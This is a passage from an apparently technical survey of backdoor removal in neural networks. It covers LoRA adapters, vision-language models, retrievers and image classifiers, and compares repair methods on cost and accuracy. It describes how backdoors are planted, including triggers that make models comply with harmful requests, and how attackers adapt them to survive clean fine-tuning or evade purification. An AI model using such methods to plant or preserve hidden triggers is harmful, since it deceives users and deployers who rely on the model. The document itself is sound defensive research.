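The most common addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, the kind that Fu and Gao studied. It leaves a base weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds sBA, where s is a scaling factor and B and A are thin matrices. If W₀ is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, A and B together hold 262,144 numbers, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W₀.

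According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy one after only a quick check. A downloaded adapter may bring a backdoor into a clean base model, or the base model may already contain the backdoor when the user trains a clean adapter on top. In the second case, training does not change the backdoored weights in W₀, so the adapter can only counteract them.

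### Image-classifier methods on vision-language models

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tests four of the older methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models have an image encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts image features into a form the language model can use. The connector, which the paper calls an adapter, is an ordinary small network, not a low-rank adapter.

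The attacker fine-tuned only the connector, on 3,000 images with questions and answers. Between 10% and 30% of the images carried a trigger and trained the model to write "you have been hacked lol". Four of the six attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SSBA) came from image classification. In the other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, the model inserts the phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

The attack success rates are averages over the six attacks, for writing captions and for answering questions about images. OrthoPurify is the paper's own method. Clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning each used 1,000 clean examples, ANP used 500 on LLaVA and 128 on Qwen3-VL, and channel Lipschitz pruning needed none.

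| Method | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.6% | 95.6% | 51.2% | 16.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 26.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 51.9% |
| ANP | 53.4% | 53.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 32.0% | 49.8% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

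None of the four older methods was reliable, and the averages combine very different results for different attacks. Fine-pruning cut BadNets' success rate to 0.6% on LLaVA captions but left it at 96.9% on Qwen3-VL captions. Clean fine-tuning achieved its average of 16.9% only by badly damaging the model. It nearly removed five of the six backdoors, but the score for answering ordinary questions fell from about 84 to between 9 and 65.

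The settings may explain some of the failures. ANP's limit on weight changes was 0.012, compared with 0.4 in the original CIFAR-10 tests. ANP left all six success rates on Qwen3-VL captions unchanged, so it probably removed little that mattered. Weak settings do not explain why channel Lipschitz pruning also failed on Qwen3-VL. Its cut-off was one standard deviation above the mean, rather than the three to four its inventors recommend, so it pruned more aggressively than usual.

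### Projecting out suspect directions

OrthoPurify looks for the backdoor in directions rather than neurons. Let W₀ be the public weights of a layer before fine-tuning, W the suspect weights, and ΔW = W − W₀ the update. Any such matrix splits into a sum

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

in which each term responds to one pattern vᵢ in the layer's input and changes the output along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. A pattern can involve every input to the layer, so removing one is different from removing a neuron. The method has four steps:

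1. Calculate ΔW and keep its ten strongest input patterns.
2. Fine-tune the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and keep the ten strongest patterns of that update.
3. Match the two sets of patterns as closely as possible and measure the angles between them. An angle near 0° means that clean training produces the same pattern, and one near 90° means that it does not.
4. Collect the suspect patterns with angles above 50° in a matrix D and remove them from the update:

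W′ = W − ΔW·DDᵀ

The columns of D have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so W′D = W₀D. This means the repaired layer gives the same output as the public one for inputs along the suspect directions. For example, if fine-tuning changed a neuron's weights by (0.3, 0.4) and the suspect direction is (0, 1), the repair keeps the change of 0.3 and undoes the change of 0.4.

When the researchers compared backdoored updates with those of a fully trained clean model, most angles were below 30°, but one was above 70° in all six attacks. Removing the three suspect directions from LLaVA's BadNets model reduced attack success to 0%. Removing three of the top ten at random left it at 71% on average, and removing the three most like those from clean training left it at 84%.

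The backdoor depends on more than the suspect directions, however. A model that kept only those directions of the update showed the backdoor weakly. For WaNet and SSBA, removing the directions that most resembled clean training also stopped the attack, though it lowered caption quality more. These backdoors evidently depend on some of the directions the normal task uses, much as some backdoors in image classifiers share neurons with the normal task.

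The method needs the public weights from before the attack, which owners of fine-tuned models can often download. It also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion weights of LLaVA. On models that had never contained a backdoor, it raised the clean score in three of four tests. In the fourth, on LLaVA questions, the score fell from 71.0 to 66.9.

An attacker who knows the method can penalise updates that differ from clean training. With the usual 50° threshold, BadNets attacks trained this way still succeeded 91% to 96% of the time across a range of penalties. Lowering the threshold to 20° cut their success rate to 0% at every penalty tested, with little harm to the captions in most cases. The defender has no trigger to test with, so the researchers advise choosing the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance.

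In the paper's relearning test on LLaVA, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore high attack success after fine-pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning. Attack success rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. The fine-pruning result is more informative because fine-pruning had cut the two attacks' success rates to 0.6% and 3.7%, whereas channel Lipschitz pruning had left them at 60% and 51%. The test did not include a clean model for comparison, so it can be used to rank the repairs but cannot establish that OrthoPurify erased anything.

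### Why a clean adapter leaves a backdoor in place

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, study backdoors in the base model. They poisoned three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA) with a rare string or a fixed sentence as the trigger, then fine-tuned them on clean data for text classification. These are attack success rates, averaged over the six combinations of model and trigger:

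| Task | After full fine-tuning | After training an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36.1% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 54.5% | 95.9% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 99.6% | 99.97% |

After fine-tuning with adapters, every backdoor still succeeded at least 84% of the time. Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more on the two sentiment tasks, where it can overwrite the poisoned weights, but it did no better on grammar, so adapters are not the only reason backdoors survive.

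A natural explanation is that two thin matrices cannot express the change required. Luong and Chen argue that the size and direction of the adapter's change matter more than its rank. Their analysis treats the model as a single linear layer. As before, the margin is the score of the attacker's class minus that of the correct class. Leaving out a constant that both terms share, the margin on a triggered input is at most

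ρ_bd·σ_pre − s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the base weights and the adapter's product BA can stretch an input. The other symbols are numbers between 0 and 1:

- ρ_bd is how strongly the base weights push the triggered input towards the attacker's class.
- ρ_cl is how strongly the adapter pushes clean inputs towards the correct class.
- ρ_tr is how much the trigger can disturb the adapter's own response.

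If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the margin is negative, and the backdoor fails, once

s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.6, ρ_tr is 0.1, and the base weights can stretch an input 20 times as much as the adapter can. The scale s then has to exceed 20. (The result requires ρ_bd to give the base model's push exactly. The paper's stated assumption, that the push is at least this strong, is too weak.)

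In the trained models, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer, partly because the poisoned models were often good at the new task before any fine-tuning. A poisoned BERT already classified 86% of the product reviews correctly, so the adapter had little to learn. Plain fine-tuning of image classifiers stalled for the same reason.

Luong and Chen tested the idea by increasing the scale of a trained adapter on LLaMA. Attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts. At a scale of 128, however, clean accuracy also fell, so raising the scale alone is a crude way to remove the backdoor.

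Their method, RoRA, randomly switches off a tenth of the base weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and the main directions of the base weights, where the trigger's effect may lie. After training, it scales the adapter up until σ_Δ matches σ_pre. On film reviews, this left attack success between 2% and 17%, with about the same clean accuracy. On the grammar task, the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. All of these tests involve classification, so they don't show how well the method would work on models that write long answers.

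An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning on clean data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proposes aligning the backdoor's gradients with those of the normal task, so that later clean training preserves both.

### When clean data does not correct the backdoor

These methods have worked no better in the opposite case, a backdoored adapter on a trusted base model. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for school mathematics on two Llama models and a Mistral model. They poisoned 5% of the data so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Averaged over five attacks, the backdoors succeeded 74% to 78% of the time. Fine-tuning on 300 clean examples, pruning, and CROW (a fine-tuning method that smooths the changes between layers) each changed these averages by at most 3.5 percentage points.

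The clean examples were mathematics problems, which provided little training signal for changing how the model answers harmful requests. A defender who collects clean data for the adapter's advertised task may therefore miss the behaviour that needs correcting. The paper also reports a test of what it calls fine-pruning, but the researchers removed 30% of the weights according to their size and activity and did no fine-tuning afterwards. The result therefore does not show how well fine-pruning works.

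Their own method adds a correction to the activations in the last eight layers while the model runs, without changing the weights. The correction is mainly in the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the trusted base model. Attack success fell to between 39% and 50% on average. The method is designed to suppress the backdoor, which remains in the adapter. With the correction in place, BadNets succeeded 61% of the time when an attacker had trained the adapter to preserve that direction, and 21% of the time otherwise.

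Training on refusals does not reliably remove backdoors either. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in language models survived safety training.

A shortage of clean data cannot explain every failure. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) planted a backdoor in a retriever, the model that finds documents for a question-answering system. When a question contained the word "author", the retriever favoured irrelevant passages. The attacker used 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones, and the defender had as many clean examples as the attacker.

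The researchers fine-tuned the retriever for up to 30 passes, with or without first removing the 30% of weights closest to zero. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, they scored the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones:

| Repair | Ordinary questions | Questions with the trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.6 | 28.4 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
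| Pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 28.6 |

Neither repair narrowed the gap, even though Xu and colleagues chose the length of training that gave the best score on triggered questions, a score that a real defender could not measure. On TriviaQA, a set of simpler questions, gaps of 23 to 24 points remained.

Language backdoors can go off by accident when the trigger appears in ordinary text. On 90 unaltered HotpotQA questions that contained the trigger "author", the score was 21.7 with the backdoored retriever and 56.4 with the original.

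### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

If the defender cannot find the attacker's trigger, one option is to plant a backdoor with a known trigger and train the model to ignore it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes this for language models. It relies on the two backdoors using some of the same machinery, so that disabling one weakens the other. The defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do, such as answering harmful requests. For a finished model, the repair has two steps:

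1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a chosen word, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Add harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model does not become unsafe in general.
2. Fine-tune it on 200 requests that contain the word, now paired with refusals.

To check the premise, the researchers measured the trigger-activated change of different backdoors in the same model. In the middle and later layers, the changes pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. This similarity could have arisen because the backdoors produced similar outputs, so the researchers also found text that made the model give the same harmful answers without a backdoor trigger. The text's effect on the activations was less similar to either backdoor's effect than the two backdoors'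 effects were to each other, but this comparison used only 16 prompts.

These are the attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuning in the third column used harmful requests with refusals but planted nothing first.

| Unknown trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | Pruning half of the adapter's weights | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.7% | 1.0% |
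| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 2.0% |

On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the dummy backdoor reduced the success rate of every attack to 3% or less. General usefulness, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10, rose slightly on Llama but fell by about half a point on Mistral. The method also worked when the attacker wanted the model to begin its answers with an insult, if the dummy backdoor had the same aim. A dummy backdoor for insults barely affected an attacker's backdoor for harmful requests.

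The comparison with fine-tuning on refusals is good evidence that the procedure improves on such fine-tuning, but it does not isolate the effect of planting the second backdoor. A fairer control would train the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without planting that backdoor first. On the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already worked as a trigger a third of the time before it was planted, so training the model to refuse it could weaken the original backdoor directly.

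The figures for the style trigger need particular caution because much of the 92.9% for Shakespearean style may come from the rewriting, which can disguise a harmful request, rather than from the backdoor. In another test, the researchers rewrote harmful requests in the style of the Bible, and models that had never learned this trigger failed to refuse 72% to 86% of them. Each test used a single training run and 99 prompts, so 1.0% is one answer. The paper does not test an attacker who expects the defence.

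Xu and colleagues tried a similar idea on their retriever without success, adapting BPO, a method from image classification that also plants a backdoor and then trains it away. In one version, the planted trigger made the retriever return the same document for every question. This worked on 100% of the questions checked after planting and on none after removal, so a defender who tested only the planted backdoor would have had reason to think the repair was complete. The original backdoor still worked. With its trigger, the HotpotQA score was 28.1 before the repair and 26.0 afterwards. A version that sent each question to a different wrong document did no better, at 27.5.

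This failure is hard to attribute to a difference in aim between the planted and unknown backdoors. The scores before repair are those of a second backdoor from the same paper, which makes the retriever return an article about Pavia Cathedral whatever the question. The planted backdoor also forced a single document on every question, yet removing it did not help. Xu and colleagues note that BPO was built for image classifiers and may need to be better adapted to retrieval. The planted backdoor disappears as expected whether or not the unknown one does, so a defender cannot rely on its removal as a sign that the repair worked.

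## What repair costs in clean data, accuracy and tuning

Repairing a network requires trusted images and computing time, and it lowers clean accuracy. The table below lists published results for CIFAR-10, where 1% of the training data is 500 images and 5% is 2,500.

| Method | Clean images | Attack success left | Clean accuracy lost | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 500 | 21.3% | 2.0 points | Fine-tuning after pruning |
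| ANP | 500 | 1.2% | 1.5 points | 2,000 mask updates |
| FT-SAM | 2,500 | 7.9% | None | Fine-tuning with two gradients per step |
| TSC | 2,500 | 4.1% | 3.0 points | 1,200 passes and brief fine-tuning |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | None | 2.8% | 0.7 points | None |
| RNP | 500 | 5.0% | 1.3 points | Unlearning, then mask recovery |
| FST | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.0 point | 10 passes |
| NAD | 2,500 | 7.2% | 2.7 points | Training a teacher, then about 5 passes |
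| D3 | 2,500 | 1.3% or less | At most 1.2 points | Up to 100 passes |
| Path repair | 2,500 | 1.1% | None | 100 passes and a second model |

Rows can be ranked only within two pairs. Wu and Wang tested fine-pruning and ANP on the same six attacks, and Peng and colleagues tested FT-SAM and TSC on another six. Every other row comes from a separate study with its own networks, attacks and poisoning rates. Path repair's figure covers a single trigger, a white block, while RNP's is an average over 12 attacks. NAD's averages include one attack on traffic signs.

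Results can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of method. ANP left an attack success rate of 1.2% in the paper that introduced it, 14.3% in the paper that introduced RNP and 18.2% in the one that introduced channel Lipschitz pruning. Model averaging is not in the table because most tests of it used text and it needs other models instead of clean images.

### Comparisons under one protocol

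BackdoorBench avoids this problem by running every method on the same poisoned models. For the expanded version, Wu and colleagues tested 16 defences against 12 attacks at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and four networks, for a total of 11,492 combinations. With 5% poisoning and a PreAct-ResNet18, most defences kept clean accuracy close to its original level, so they differed mainly in how much of the backdoor they left. Most removed BadNets easily, but Blended, an attack almost as old, was hard to remove on all four datasets, so a method tested mainly on BadNets will look better than it is.

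The poisoning rate can also change which method looks best. After fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD, attack success first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell steeply. To explain this, Wu and colleagues examined models with an LC backdoor. Before repair, the model labelled 99% of the clean set correctly at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%, which gave fine-tuning more errors to correct. Channel Lipschitz pruning mostly did worse as the rate rose, perhaps because more neurons then carried the backdoor.

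An even larger comparison, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, covers 16 repair methods in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

*SoK*, the survey of 183 defence papers, documents how much protocols differ. Most papers used about three datasets and one to three kinds of network. Over 73% tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% used ImageNet. By the survey's detailed count, about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, although its introduction says that researchers almost never do. Only about 5% reported running time, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

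The survey's experiments, which ran 15 defences with their default settings, suggest that this last omission matters. On CIFAR-100 models that had never been attacked, average accuracy was 68.3% with NAD and 39.6% with I-BAU, compared with 82.4% with BadExpert, which mostly preserves accuracy. I-BAU also had one of the most consistent attack success rates across datasets, but on ImageNet it reduced clean accuracy to almost zero, much like the ruined network that labels everything "ship". The researchers accept that default settings probably understate what several methods can do. However, a defender without the trigger may have little else to guide the choice of settings.

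The survey also found that about 65% of papers at AI conferences reported attack success, but only 48% reported clean accuracy. Papers that omit clean accuracy risk reporting what Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) call "false wins" in *TimeGuard*. They tested repairs on models that forecast series of measurements, such as road traffic, where the attacker wants a triggered forecast to follow a chosen pattern. A repair can push the forecast away from that pattern simply by making all forecasts worse.

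In one test with a fixed random trigger, fine-pruning partially repaired the model, raising the distance from the attacker's pattern by 78% and the error on clean data by 8%. The invertible masks of Dunnett and colleagues raised the clean error by 9% but left that distance unchanged, so the model lost accuracy without being repaired.

### Damage to single classes

Even when a study reports clean accuracy, an average can hide a large loss in one class. Song and colleagues measure this damage by comparing each class before and after the repair. If A_c is the model's accuracy on class c, the change and the class-wise preservation loss are

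R_c = A_c(after) − A_c(before)

D_c = max(0, −R_c)

The loss is zero for a class that improves or stays the same. The change in overall accuracy is the weighted sum

ΔA = Σ_c w_c R_c

where w_c is the share of test images that belong to class c. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of equal size, so every weight is 0.01. If one class loses 25 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. If another class gains 25 points at the same time, overall accuracy does not change at all.

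A repair that is almost perfect by the usual measures, attack success and overall accuracy, can still make some classes much less accurate. When Song and colleagues used D3 to repair a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor, attack success fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points. But in each of three runs, one class lost between 24 and 26 points. The 20 worst-hit classes lost 11 points on average, or about 223 correct answers out of their 2,000 test images. Gains in the other 80 classes more than offset these losses in the overall average.

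The study also offers a fairer comparison of methods than the opening table, because every method repaired the same backdoored model with the same clean images. These are the results for BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 clean images:

| Method | Attack success left | Overall accuracy | Average loss, worst 20 classes | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 points | 7.1 points | 13.7 points |
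| Fine-pruning | 3.7% | −0.6 points | 6.5 points | 16.0 points |
| NAD | 0.9% | −9.0 points | 22.0 points | 30.3 points |
| ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 points | 12.4 points | 52.0 points |
| I-BAU | 0.8% | −4.6 points | 17.3 points | 29.0 points |
| D3 | 2.1% | −7.7 points | 18.2 points | 29.7 points |

The two oldest methods did best here, but BadNets is the easiest of the common attacks to remove. Against Input-Aware, fine-tuning and NAD never got attack success down to 10%, at any stage of training or on any of the three datasets in the main tests. Fine-pruning, ANP, I-BAU and D3 all did.

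ANP hit the attacker's target class hardest in all three runs. A likely reason is that some of the neurons that push triggered images towards this class also help the network recognise its real members. But a defender cannot watch only the target class, even after guessing which one it is, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair it was never the worst-hit. Different repairs also tended to damage different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit classes of two repairs, the two lists typically shared only 22% of the classes that appeared on either.

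A repair can raise a model's overall accuracy while sharply lowering its accuracy on one class. On GTSRB, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points after an Input-Aware attack, but accuracy on one traffic sign fell by 25 points. In a driving system, that loss could be dangerous, depending on the sign.

Small losses are harder to interpret because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 classes will usually show some loss by chance. Losses of 25 or 52 points are far too large to be due to chance. The study did not apply the same repairs to a clean model, so its results cannot separate the damage caused by removing a backdoor from that caused by training on a small set, though the model's owner loses the same accuracy either way.

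A defender would struggle to measure these changes in accuracy. A clean set of 2,500 CIFAR-100 images has about 25 per class, so a single image shifts the measured accuracy for its class by about four percentage points. Many defenders would also have used the same images for the repair, which makes the repaired model look more accurate than it is.

### How good the clean set has to be

Most experiments take the clean set from the same collection as the training data. A defender who downloads a model may have to gather images elsewhere. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested what difference this makes. They repaired CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of clean set, each about 5% of the size of the training data:

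- **Reserved:** CIFAR-10 images kept out of training.
- **Brightness:** images with altered brightness.
- **Synthetic:** images from a generative model.
- **External:** matching images from ImageNet, reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

For a BadNets backdoor, these were the clean accuracy and attack success after repair:

| Clean set | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | ANP | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
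| Reserved | 88.7% / 1.9% | 90.2% / 1.2% | 89.0% / 1.3% | 86.8% / 0.7% |
| Brightness | 88.2% / 1.6% | 89.7% / 1.6% | 86.9% / 0.3% | 87.6% / 1.7% |
| Synthetic | 86.2% / 3.2% | 87.8% / 0.8% | 88.4% / 0.5% | 88.5% / 0.4% |
| External | 76.4% / 1.7% | 79.7% / 0.8% | 82.7% / 0% | 79.9% / 0.8% |

Repair removed the backdoor with every clean set, but accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points more with external images than with reserved ones. ANP lost less accuracy than plain fine-tuning, probably because it only removes neurons and cannot retrain the others to suit the new images. The loss was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder task, where a model with a BadNets backdoor was only 15.4% accurate after FT-SAM with synthetic images.

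Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images the model had already seen in training preserved accuracy best but did little against the Blended attack, where unfamiliar images worked better. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored values. For attacks that familiar images already removed, unfamiliar ones sometimes made the results less predictable.

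To make poorly matched images more useful, Wei and colleagues alter each one slightly before the repair, so that the suspect model becomes more confident of its correct label. They call this guided input calibration:

min over g of Σ ℓ(f(g(x)), y), subject to ‖g(x) − x‖ ≤ δ

Here f is the suspect model, g(x) the altered image, y its correct label, ℓ the classification loss and δ the largest change allowed. In the experiments, no pixel changed by more than 0.1. With external images, calibration raised accuracy from 76.4%, the result of plain fine-tuning, to 85.1%, and the BadNets attack still failed. On Tiny ImageNet, calibration raised accuracy from 15.4% to 39.6%, but the model was still badly damaged.

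When a backdoored model is the guide, the easiest way to raise its confidence on an image from the target class might be to add something like the trigger. Training on such images with their correct label would strengthen the backdoor. Wei and colleagues report that the altered images did not resemble poisoned ones, but attack success rose slightly in several tests, by at most about one percentage point in their main comparison.

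Having too few examples is a separate problem. The same 5% gives a defender 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. On GTSRB it gives 46 on average, and fewer for the rarer signs. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) tests with as few as one image per class, or ten for all of CIFAR-10, and compares its method with NAD, ANP and others. The researchers tuned those other methods to work as well as possible against various attacks, which a real defender with ten images and without the trigger could not do.

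The clean set might also be poisoned. Wei and colleagues did not test this case, and they chose their familiar images with perfect knowledge of which ones the attacker had altered, whereas a real filter makes mistakes. If 2,500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and a filter catches 99% of them, the remaining 47,525 images include 25 poisoned ones. A clean set of 2,500 drawn from the remaining images would contain one or two poisoned ones.

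Even one poisoned image in a supposedly clean set may be enough to matter. In relearning tests by Min and colleagues, a single Blended image among 1,000 almost completely restored the backdoor in models repaired with FST. Because those models had already been repaired, the result does not show how a first repair would go with such a set. But a defender who fine-tuned on it would be training the network on the same kind of data as the relearning test.

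### Choosing settings without the trigger

A defender usually sets pruning thresholds, learning rates and loss weights by deciding how much clean accuracy they can accept losing, then repairing as strongly as that limit allows. The rule for NAD's β follows the same approach.

The accuracy loss a defender accepts determines how much of the backdoor survives. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that, for several defences, the attack weakened roughly linearly as the defender gave up more accuracy. To keep the loss within two points, the researchers had to make fine-pruning milder.

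A defender who knew the slope of this line could choose a sensible limit, but measuring the slope requires having the trigger. The slope also varies between methods and may not be constant. For example, RNP removed most of a BadNets backdoor between two neighbouring thresholds.

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) recommend reporting the whole trade-off curve instead of one point on it, because the right balance depends on what the model is for. Their repair method keeps a frozen copy of the suspect model and trains the original so that its internal features differ as much as possible from the copy's, while staying accurate on trusted images. It repaired every model they tested and lowered accuracy by at most two points, using 500 images for CIFAR-10 and about 32,000 for ImageNet (2.5% of the dataset). The attackers in these tests could change only the training data. Lukas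 and Kerschbaum found that attackers who control the model's weights can plant backdoors that are harder to remove.

Some methods need more careful tuning than others. In BackdoorBench's tests with BadNets and Blended, changing I-BAU's main setting had little effect on attack success or accuracy, but pruning methods such as ANP and channel Lipschitz pruning were very sensitive to their thresholds. No loss weight worked well for NAD, because high values badly damaged accuracy and low values left the Blended backdoor working.

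A setting that works on one model can also fail on another with the same backdoor. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) re-examines the sunglasses backdoor that fine-pruning removed in 2018. When the researchers trained the backdoored network with different hyperparameters, such as another learning rate or batch size, clean images also activated the backdoor neurons, and fine-pruning failed. Practising on a planted backdoor, as Wu and Wang suggest, has the same weakness because the defender does not know how the attacker trained the suspect model.

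Published results often avoid the problem by using information that a defender lacks. According to *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), some competitions give participants models with known backdoors, planted by the same or similar attacks as those in the final test. The paper calls this a supervised defence, and adds that a defender who has models known to be clean could use one of them instead. Song and colleagues also used attack success to select their repaired models. For each method, they kept only versions with at most 10% attack success and chose the most accurate. This suited their search for hidden damage in repairs that seem good, but it makes all six methods look easier to use than they are.

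Even clean accuracy is hard to measure with a small clean set. If a model's true accuracy is p, an estimate from n separate images has a typical error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For an accuracy of 93%, the standard error is 1.1 points with 500 test images and 0.5 points with 2,500. RNP's usual limit of about two points is not much more than the error with 500 images. Testing the original and repaired models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but the defender has to hold those images out, which leaves fewer for the repair.

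### Repair compared with retraining

Whether a defender can afford to train a new, clean network instead depends mainly on the data. In their path repair experiments, Zhao and colleagues also trained new networks on the clean set alone:

| Clean images | CIFAR-10, new VGG | CIFAR-10, path repair | SVHN, new ResNet | SVHN, path repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50% | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 83% | 75% | 94% |
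| 250 | 30% | 77% | 34% | 89% |
| 50 | 20% | 63% | 12% | 82% |

On CIFAR-10, training a new network is not an adequate alternative to repairing the old one. Reading house numbers is an easier task, and a new ResNet trained on 2,500 images was only nine percentage points less accurate than the repaired model. With 250 images, the gap grows to 55 points. Some defenders might accept the nine-point loss to be certain that the backdoor is gone.

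Saving computing time is a weaker argument for repair, at least for small networks. Song and colleagues trained most of their CIFAR-10 models for 100 passes over 50,000 images, or 5 million images processed in total. Multiplying the number of passes by the size of the clean set gives a rough comparison for each repair. The settings below are also theirs, except those for TSC, which come from Peng and colleagues.

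| Repair | Images processed | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|
| FST, 10 passes over 1,000 images | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| RNP, up to 40 passes over 1,000 images | 40,000 | 0.8% |
| NAD, up to 30 passes over 2,500 images | 75,000 | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning or D3, up to 100 passes over 2,500 images | 250,000 | 5% |
| ANP, 2,000 batches of up to 256 images | About 500,000 | 10% |
| Fine-pruning, seven settings with 100 passes each | 1,750,000 | 35% |
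| TSC, 1,200 passes over 2,500 images | 3,000,000 | 60% |

These counts leave out ANP's search for harmful changes to the neurons and the computation NAD uses to run the teacher alongside the student. Even without that work, the most intensive repair takes more than half as much computation as training a new network. Fine-pruning takes little computation at any one setting, but trying seven settings takes over a third of a full training run, because the network has to be fine-tuned again at each pruning level.

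A defender with a clean copy of the whole training set would therefore have little reason to repair a model this small instead of retraining it. Most defenders have a few thousand clean images at best, and retraining a model with billions of weights would be too expensive even with a full set of clean data.
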